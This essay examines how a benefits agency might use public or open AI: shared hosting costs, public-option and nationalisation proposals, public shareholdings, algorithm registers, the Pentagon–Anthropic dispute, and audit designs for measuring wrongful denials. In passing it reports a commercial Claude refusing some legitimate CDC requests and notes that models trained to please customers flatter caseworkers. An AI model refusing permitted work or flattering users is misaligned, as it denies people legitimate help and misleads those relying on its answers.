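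Tan and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that promote or build public AI, acknowledge weaknesses in open models. European countries trained so many separate models for their own languages that no project had enough computing power to match the most capable models. Open models are also often less safe than closed ones, because developers release them as research products. Testing models for dangerous behaviour and monitoring them in use require steady funding, which volunteers and poorly funded institutes can't guarantee. Tan and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for hosting and upkeep as well as training.

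An agency can afford to host a model itself, but sharing makes hosting much cheaper. If a server with eight processors costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year, an agency that needs two servers and five staff at $160,000 each would pay about $1.1 million a year. Ten agencies hosting separately would pay $11 million. If they shared 12 servers and ten staff, the total would be about $3.3 million, or $330,000 each. Caseworkers' corrections could also improve the system for all ten agencies, whereas Tan and colleagues note that such feedback normally stays with whichever organisation runs a copy of the model. However, a bad update would reach all ten agencies on the same day, so the host should try each update at one agency first.

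Hosting a model doesn't change the choices its developer made. If the model's answers flatter caseworkers because the developer trained it to please customers, they will still do so on a public server. A company such as Meta can also stop releasing models or tighten the licence on the next one. The agency could keep using its old version, but it would gradually fall behind agencies with newer models.

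### A public option

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, brought the public option to a wider audience on 31 May 2026 with "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands". New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026) summarises his view as being that the debate has focused on preventing harm and neglected how AI could benefit the public, and that achieving those benefits would take deliberate investment in data, financing and computing power. His argument is closer to Mozilla's worry about what companies never build than to the claim that companies take too little care.

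Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) make the case about carelessness in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. They want federal or state governments to develop and run models under democratic control, and expect companies to match these public models to win business. Their example is Apertus. They admit it doesn't seriously compete with the latest commercial models on performance, but think it far exceeds them in transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright.

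In *The government has no business in AI*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Nighohossian replies to Klein that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. On this view, the government would have to bid for scarce engineers and processors against the richest companies in history. Legislators would fight over where to put the data centres, and would probably add conditions such as union labour or American-made equipment, as they did with subsidies for chip factories. Nighohossian also cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website.

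The objections about speed and cost are strong, and Apertus's lag behind the leading models supports them. Healthcare.gov is a less convincing example. Sitaraman and Pascal blame the same failure on contracting out, since companies did much of the building. Both readings fit the facts, because the government managed its contractors badly and had too few people able to judge their work. Nighohossian, who opposes public AI, also concedes that government is fairly good at running programmes with well-defined rules, such as sending out pension payments. This is an argument for the benefits agency's narrow tool.

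Supporters have two replies to the charge that government can't keep up. Tan and colleagues want enough public money for open models to compete with closed ones. The OECD.AI article on the Bertelsmann Stiftung proposals recommends reducing dependence on commercial systems and serving public needs, rather than trying to compete with those systems. It accepts that most projects will still rely on commercial chips and cloud computing. Lockwood might find the second position easier to agree with, having argued that the public sector can't build a shadow version of the AI industry and that both already share open software such as PyTorch, a toolkit for training models.

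A modest public model that doesn't try to match commercial ones is easier to achieve, but it loses much of its value as a benchmark because it puts pressure on commercial developers only on tasks where it is good enough. This loss matters little in sensitive public uses, where a claimant can't switch to the public model anyway. An agency that wants a careful claims tool would gain more from a good small model and money for testing than from a national chatbot.

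### Nationalising a laboratory

In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the government should take over the two companies if they fail in the market. They think the companies may never make lasting profits, because a new model loses its value within months, the best models are much alike, and free competitors are only a few months behind. Under their proposal, public institutions similar to the national laboratories would take over the research, and the computing would be run as a regulated utility, like water or electricity. They expect this to produce open models with no adverts, trained on properly licensed data, and to waste less energy on rival training runs.

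Schneier and Sanders's account of the market weakens their proposal. If free models are only a few months behind the leading ones, a government could host those for a small fraction of the cost of running a frontier laboratory. Schneier and Sanders would probably answer that the companies' value lies in their researchers, who keep producing new ideas. But they also want to cut pay to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied staff leave. Within days of the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A market collapse would reduce rival offers, but Google and others could still hire the best people. Operating the laboratories through non-profit contractors, as at Oak Ridge, would allow more flexibility on pay.

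In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues that markets are a process of discovery, in which many firms try different ideas and the failures disappear, whereas under nationalisation officials would decide which technical approaches to fund. This is a good argument against a single national laboratory, especially while nobody knows how to make models reliable. It hardly applies to an agency that writes its own claims tool, since that adds to the number of approaches being tried.

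Public ownership also carries a danger of political control. Michael Bloomberg (2026), in *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea*, warns that a government with a share in AI companies could distort what their models tell people. Full ownership would make that easier. In welfare, a minister might want an assistant that is vague about appeal rights. A nationalised laboratory would also find it hard to refuse an unsuitable use, because the customer would be its owner. The danger remains without public ownership. In 2026, OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, although the government owned none of its shares. Publishing the model and its instructions would give outsiders a chance to notice interference, whoever owned the laboratory.

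### Proposals for a public shareholding

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by the senator's office, gives the details. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI work. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

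The senator's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion and expects a 5% annual dividend to pay every American more than $1,000. If the money came from the companies' ordinary dividends, they would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because the private owners of the other half of the shares would receive the same amount. The office also says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The Treasury wouldn't have paid for the shares, so in that sense it couldn't lose money. But if share prices halved, the fund's value would halve too, and people who relied on the payments could lose income.

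OpenAI's offer is much smaller. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out policy ideas that the company called "early and exploratory". They included a public wealth fund for every citizen, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. In July, the *Financial Times* (2026) reported that the company had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at $42.6 billion and reports that Altman wants every leading American developer to contribute the same share. The idea is modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

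If OpenAI's stake were divided equally among about 340 million Americans, each person's share would be worth $125, and a 5% payout would give them about $6 a year. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, the senator said Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the 50% plan.

### Whether a shareholding weakens regulation

Suppose a rule requiring longer safety tests would reduce OpenAI's value by 2%, or about $17 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose about $850 million, and one with 50% would lose $8.5 billion. The public would share the benefits, which might never appear in any account. An official who must balance a budget would therefore have a reason to reject the rule, much as the benefits agency has a reason to overlook wrongful denials that it records as savings.

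A 5% shareholding in OpenAI would give the US government a reason to protect that particular company. The government already has an interest in corporate profits, because it takes 21% of most of them in tax, but the tax applies to whichever company makes the profit. If a more careful start-up took customers from OpenAI, tax revenue needn't fall, but the value of the government's shares would. Bloomberg makes a similar point about large firms using the arrangement to keep out small ones, and would rather fix the tax code. If every large developer gave up 5%, the state would have less reason to favour one of them, but it would still have a reason to favour them all over newcomers.

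Sanders and Schneier also prefer taxes, such as one on the energy that data centres use. The state would still have a financial interest in the industry, since revenue would rise as people used more AI, but that interest wouldn't be tied to the share price of a few companies. The tax would also make careless overuse more expensive.

Both sides appeal to Norway. Sanders and Schneier argue that its wealth fund's oil holdings haven't made oil companies greener, and that the government's dependence on such companies has held back its climate policy. Morin (2026), who writes a newsletter on business risk and is suspicious of OpenAI's offer, sets out the opposing case that Norway owns part of most of the world's large companies and still regulates. Neither example fits well. The fund invests only abroad, so Norway doesn't regulate most of what it holds. The country's dependence on oil comes mainly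 from taxing the industry and the state's direct majority holding in the oil company Equinor. Equinor is the closer parallel to a government that owns half of each AI company, but the effect of the shares is hard to separate from that of the taxes.

The American case is more awkward because the government would be checking, buying and part-owning the same products. Morin notes that a June 2026 order set up a voluntary system for the government to examine new models for up to 30 days before release, and that another directive told security agencies to adopt advanced models faster. Even without corruption, a health department choosing between OpenAI's software and a foundation's might feel some pressure to support the government's investment. The *Financial Times* reported that the gift could help secure good relations with the administration, which is a poor reason for a government that regulates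 AI to accept it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the laboratories may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own lack of profits.

Safeguards could reduce the conflict of interest. Morin suggests non-voting shares, an independent manager with legal protection, and barriers between the fund and the agencies that review models. But non-voting shares would mainly provide money, and the senator wants the shares mainly so that the public can block harmful decisions. Voting shares would give the public some of that control, but they would also create a conflict of interest.

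There is no direct evidence yet of how an American stake in an AI laboratory would affect regulation. If some laboratories gave the government shares and others refused, researchers could compare how long it held back each laboratory's models and how many contracts each received. Until then, the incentive is a good reason for caution, especially about a 50% stake. Neither proposal would do much for the disability claimant, because a commission overseeing several trillion dollars of shares is unlikely to ask whether a supplier rechecked 200 refusals last month.

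### Matching the form to the system

For the benefits-eligibility tool, the director should choose between the agency's own team and the foundation. The case for removing the owner is strong because the rules are public, errors are hard for a buyer to see, and an owner could gain a lot by neglecting them. The choice between the team and the foundation depends partly on the agency's size. If the in-house system costs about $3 million a year, including independent tests, an agency with 100,000 claims a year pays $30 per claim, and one with 10,000 pays $300. A large agency can reasonably build its own system, but a small one would do better to join others in commissioning a foundation, with a flat fee, public ownership of the code and no savings target for either side.

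The case for public provision is weaker for hospital risk scores. Hospitals can eventually see who became ill, so they can hold a company to its promises more easily than a benefits agency can. Invention is also worth more here, as the second version of Epic's sepsis model showed. But one hospital has too few patients to build or check a score well. If a hospital has 300 sepsis cases a year, a group that makes up a tenth of its patients would account for about 30 of them. Twenty such hospitals together would have about 600 cases from that group. The hospitals could pay a non-profit to maintain a simple published score and test commercial products against it on their pooled records. Each hospital could then buy a product if it clearly beat the free score and passed a local test, and otherwise use the free score.

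A general assistant that finds rules, summarises files and drafts letters for caseworkers needs a large model that no single agency could sensibly train, so the natural choice is a shared public host running an open model. The host should pick the model that performs best on the agencies' own tasks, even if a company trained it. If every open model produces too many invented facts, the agency can buy access to a commercial one for a fixed fee, with a guaranteed version and no use of claimants' data for training. In either case, the agency should log caseworkers' questions, because once they ask whether to refuse a claim, they are using the assistant in place of the eligibility tool, and it has not passed the tests set for that tool.

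## Running a public system and measuring whether it is safer

If the director chooses the agency's own team, no owner gains from skipped checks, but the minister may still want the backlog cleared by spring, and the finance ministry may still want to save money. The agency would also be judging its own work. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane calls it absurd to assume that either government interests or corporate practices match the public interest, and asks for independent audits and public inventories of government AI.

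### Checks on a public operator

A savings target is the most dangerous of these pressures because wrongful denials would help to meet it, as false debts did under Robodebt. The ministry could instead count only savings that don't depend on refusing anyone, both in its budget and in the team's objectives. For example, if the software saves caseworkers 15 minutes on each of 100,000 claims, whether they approve or refuse it, that frees 25,000 hours, worth $1 million at $40 an hour. The agency would still have a reason to hurry caseworkers, so someone has to monitor how long they spend on refusals.

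Legal review before launch costs little, but Robodebt went ahead despite the lawyers' warning, so a review needs consequences. The agency could publish a summary of the advice and require an outside lawyer to confirm that the method is lawful before the first refusal goes out. It should repeat the review whenever a tribunal rejects the method. Dutch public bodies have a related duty to assess an algorithm's effect on fundamental rights before they use it (*Global Index on Responsible AI*, 2026), but a body that assesses itself can still ignore an unwelcome finding.

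An independent assessor is harder to ignore if it can publish without the agency's permission. It also needs a right to see the agency's records, since US agencies have given even Congress's auditors incomplete answers. Publishing a finding doesn't guarantee that the agency will fix the problem, as the reviews of PATTERN showed, so the agency should have to respond to each finding by a fixed date.

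Many agencies promise that a person makes the final decision. The director can test this by adding 50 old claims with deliberately wrong recommendations to the caseworkers' queue. If the caseworkers correct only ten, the software is in effect making most of the decisions. To appeal effectively, people need a letter that gives the real reason for the decision, a realistic deadline and free help. For people already receiving a benefit, the agency could also keep paying until the appeal ends, so that delay costs the agency money instead of leaving the claimant without the benefit.

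A stop rule sets out in advance which result will lead the agency to switch the system off. Without one, a team that has spent two years on the software will usually find a reason to try another adjustment. Suppose the assessor audits 400 eligible claims each quarter, and the agency has agreed to stop if the software wrongly refused 48 or more of them (12%). The rule would trigger less than 1% of the time if the true rate of wrongful refusals is 8%, and about 95% of the time if it has risen to 15%. The assessor should apply the rule, because a minister who has announced the system will be reluctant to do so. The agency also needs enough staff to work without the software. Having them made it easier for Amsterdam to abandon Smart Check.

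### What algorithm registers have achieved

A public register of the algorithms that government bodies use, and what they use them for, should let claimants, lawyers and journalists find out that a system exists. Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, dates from November 2021, but most public bodies ignored it for years. Computer Weekly reports that in March 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, found only seven records. Eight of the 32 organisations that answered its survey said they always or usually complied. The register had 33 records when a committee of MPs complained in 2025 and asked for an update within six months, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

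Compliance then improved quickly. Registration became mandatory for central departments and many other national public bodies in 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, counts 125 records by spring 2026. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* has since counted 136 from 73 public bodies, with the benefits department among the most frequent contributors. The government-wide requirement and pressure from auditors and MPs seem to have raised compliance after encouragement alone had failed to.

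The register is still incomplete. The records published by December 2025 covered only the tools that departments had identified by the previous March, and left out the arm's-length bodies that carry out much of the government's work. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* nevertheless describes these records as giving a full picture of central government services. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions where disclosure could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. A benefits agency could use the last exemption to hide a fraud model, much as the Dutch government did with SyRI.

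No one outside a public body has to check its entries in an algorithm register. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) notes that a senior official in each body is responsible for accuracy, with no review or verification, although outsiders can read the records and raise concerns. An entry could therefore state that a caseworker makes every decision but omit that the caseworker has only two minutes for each one. The Government Digital Service has studied whether records increase public understanding and trust, but a reassuring record could also increase trust in a bad system.

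The Dutch register had a similar gap. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that government organisations had registered only 5% of the 433 AI systems they reported using or testing. Some of the unregistered systems were experiments or posed little risk, so not every omission was a failure to disclose. In the United States, an agency can keep a system out of the strictest category in the official inventory by deciding that it isn't high-impact.

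The benefits agency's register entry would be more useful if it included the assessor's latest error rates and if every refusal letter gave the entry's address. Legislators could go further and make refusals invalid when the agency hasn't registered the system used to make them. That would give the agency a strong reason to register on time and claimants' lawyers a reason to check that it had.

### When the government wants fewer limits

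These checks assume that a public body wants to be careful but is under pressure not to be. However, in a 2026 dispute over military AI, the US Defense Department openly wanted fewer limits than its supplier did.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on a new deployment of its model, Claude, and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but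 said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours.

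The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable for the department to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified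 AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and the government offered no evidence against this. A company can therefore keep a limit on how its product is used even when it stands to lose a lot of money, although a reputation for caution may also help it win other customers. The dispute also shows that when a supplier declines a use, the customer can punish it and a rival can take the work. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. If the department had built the model itself, there would have been no supplier to object.

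The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". This is a serious argument, and a similar one applies to welfare, where few people would want a software company to decide which lawful benefits an agency may pay. A supplier's restrictions can also obstruct useful work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But accountability works only if courts, legislators or voters can find out how officials use a system. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two limits.

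On a smaller scale, the director could protect a supplier's ability to object. The foundation's contract could let it decline a new use, such as automatic refusals, without losing its existing work, and let it publish its reasons. The agency could still overrule the foundation by finding another supplier, but it would have to do so in public.

### Comparing the new system with the old one

Once the system is running, the agency needs to find out whether claimants are safer than they were with the previous supplier. It should judge this by outcomes that the contract doesn't reward, as the Stockholm ambulance study did by using deaths. If the contract pays for speed, faster decisions are weak evidence of better ones. Wrongful denials and rent arrears in the months after a refusal are better measures.

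The agency should measure wrongful denials as the share of eligible claimants whom the system refuses, rather than the share of refusals that are wrong. Suppose the old system refused 200 of 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrongly, and the new one refuses 400, 32 of them wrongly. The share of refusals that are wrong has fallen from 10% to 8%, but 12 more people have lost money they were entitled to. To count eligible claimants, the agency has to audit approvals as well as denials, because many of those claimants are among the approvals. Auditing approvals also shows whether the system has reduced wrongful denials by approving nearly everyone.

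The auditors shouldn't know which system handled a claim. Two of them should independently read some of the same files to measure how often experienced reviewers disagree, because frequent disagreement would make a small improvement hard to detect.

If every office switches on the same day, a new benefit rule or a recession could look like an effect of the software. The agency can instead draw lots to decide the order. With 60 offices, for example, 15 could start each quarter, and those still waiting would be the comparison group. Suppose wrongful denials fall from 10% to 8% in the first 15 offices and from 10% to 9% in the offices that haven't switched. The new system then probably accounts for about one percentage point of the improvement, and something else for the rest.

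The agency should keep its rules, staffing and savings targets the same during the comparison. Otherwise it will struggle to tell what caused any change, as with Medicare's WISeR programme. Even then, the comparison would test only these two suppliers, and a good result for one public team wouldn't show that public teams are generally better.

Because appeals take time, counting successful ones too early makes a new system look more accurate than it is. Suppose claimants eventually win appeals against 12% of refusals, but only 4% within the first three months. In April, a system launched in January would appear to have a third of the old system's error rate, even if nothing had changed. The agency should compare refusals from both systems after the same length of time, and keep following them until nearly all the appeals have finished.

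### How many claims to audit

Suppose the old system wrongly refuses 10% of eligible claimants and the agency wants to be able to detect a fall to 8%. The number of eligible claims to audit in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the systems were equally accurate, chance would produce an apparent difference only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that if the rate really has fallen to 8%, the audit will detect the change four times in five. With these figures,

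n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

If a fifth of claimants are ineligible, auditors have to read 4,000 files in each group to find 3,200 eligible ones. At $100 a file, auditing both groups costs $800,000.

This formula treats each claim as a separate piece of evidence. But claims from the same office share caseworkers, managers and local habits, so the hundredth claim from one office adds less information than the first claim from another. When whole offices switch together, the agency has to multiply n by

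1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of audited claims per office. The letter ρ measures how alike claims from the same office are, from 0 if the office makes no difference to 1 if every claim in an office has the same result. With 100 claims per office and ρ = 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98.

| Fall to detect | Eligible claims per group, ignoring offices | Eligible claims per group, with 100 from each office | Offices per group |
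| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% to 9% | 13,500 | 40,200 | 402 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 9,600 | 96 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 1,300 | 13 |

Auditing more files in the same offices helps only up to a point. With ρ = 0.02, a simple comparison needs at least 64 offices in each group to detect a fall to 8%, however many files the auditors read. A staggered launch can reduce the number of offices needed because it also compares each office with its own earlier record, so permanent differences between offices matter less. If caseworkers can use both systems, the agency can assign claims at random within each office and avoid most of the increase in sample size, although habits learned on one system may affect decisions on the other.

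Many agencies have too few offices or too little money for even the better designs. They could pool their results with other agencies that use the same software, or accept that they will detect only a large change. A small audit that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that the systems are equally safe. With 430 claims in each group, an agency would usually miss a fall from 10% to 8%, or a similar rise.

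### Signs that the system is failing

The full comparison may take two years, so the director needs earlier warnings. A low number of appeals may be a warning, so the agency could telephone 200 people it has refused and ask whether they know they can appeal. If only 60 know, the low number of appeals is no evidence that the decisions are accurate.

A rising overturn rate is another warning, especially if it follows a software update. The agency should count cases it concedes just before a hearing as overturned, since otherwise it can lower the rate by conceding whenever it expects to lose. But the rate also depends on who appeals. If 20 people appeal and ten win, the rate is 50%. If better letters lead 100 people to appeal and 30 win, the rate falls to 30%, although appeals have corrected three times as many mistakes. The director should look at both the overturn rate and the number of decisions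 overturned, alongside the audit of people who never appealed.

Unpublished tests are harder to interpret, because a report can be late for innocent reasons. The agency should therefore announce the publication date before anyone knows the results. If the report isn't out by that date, the director should stop adding offices until it is published.
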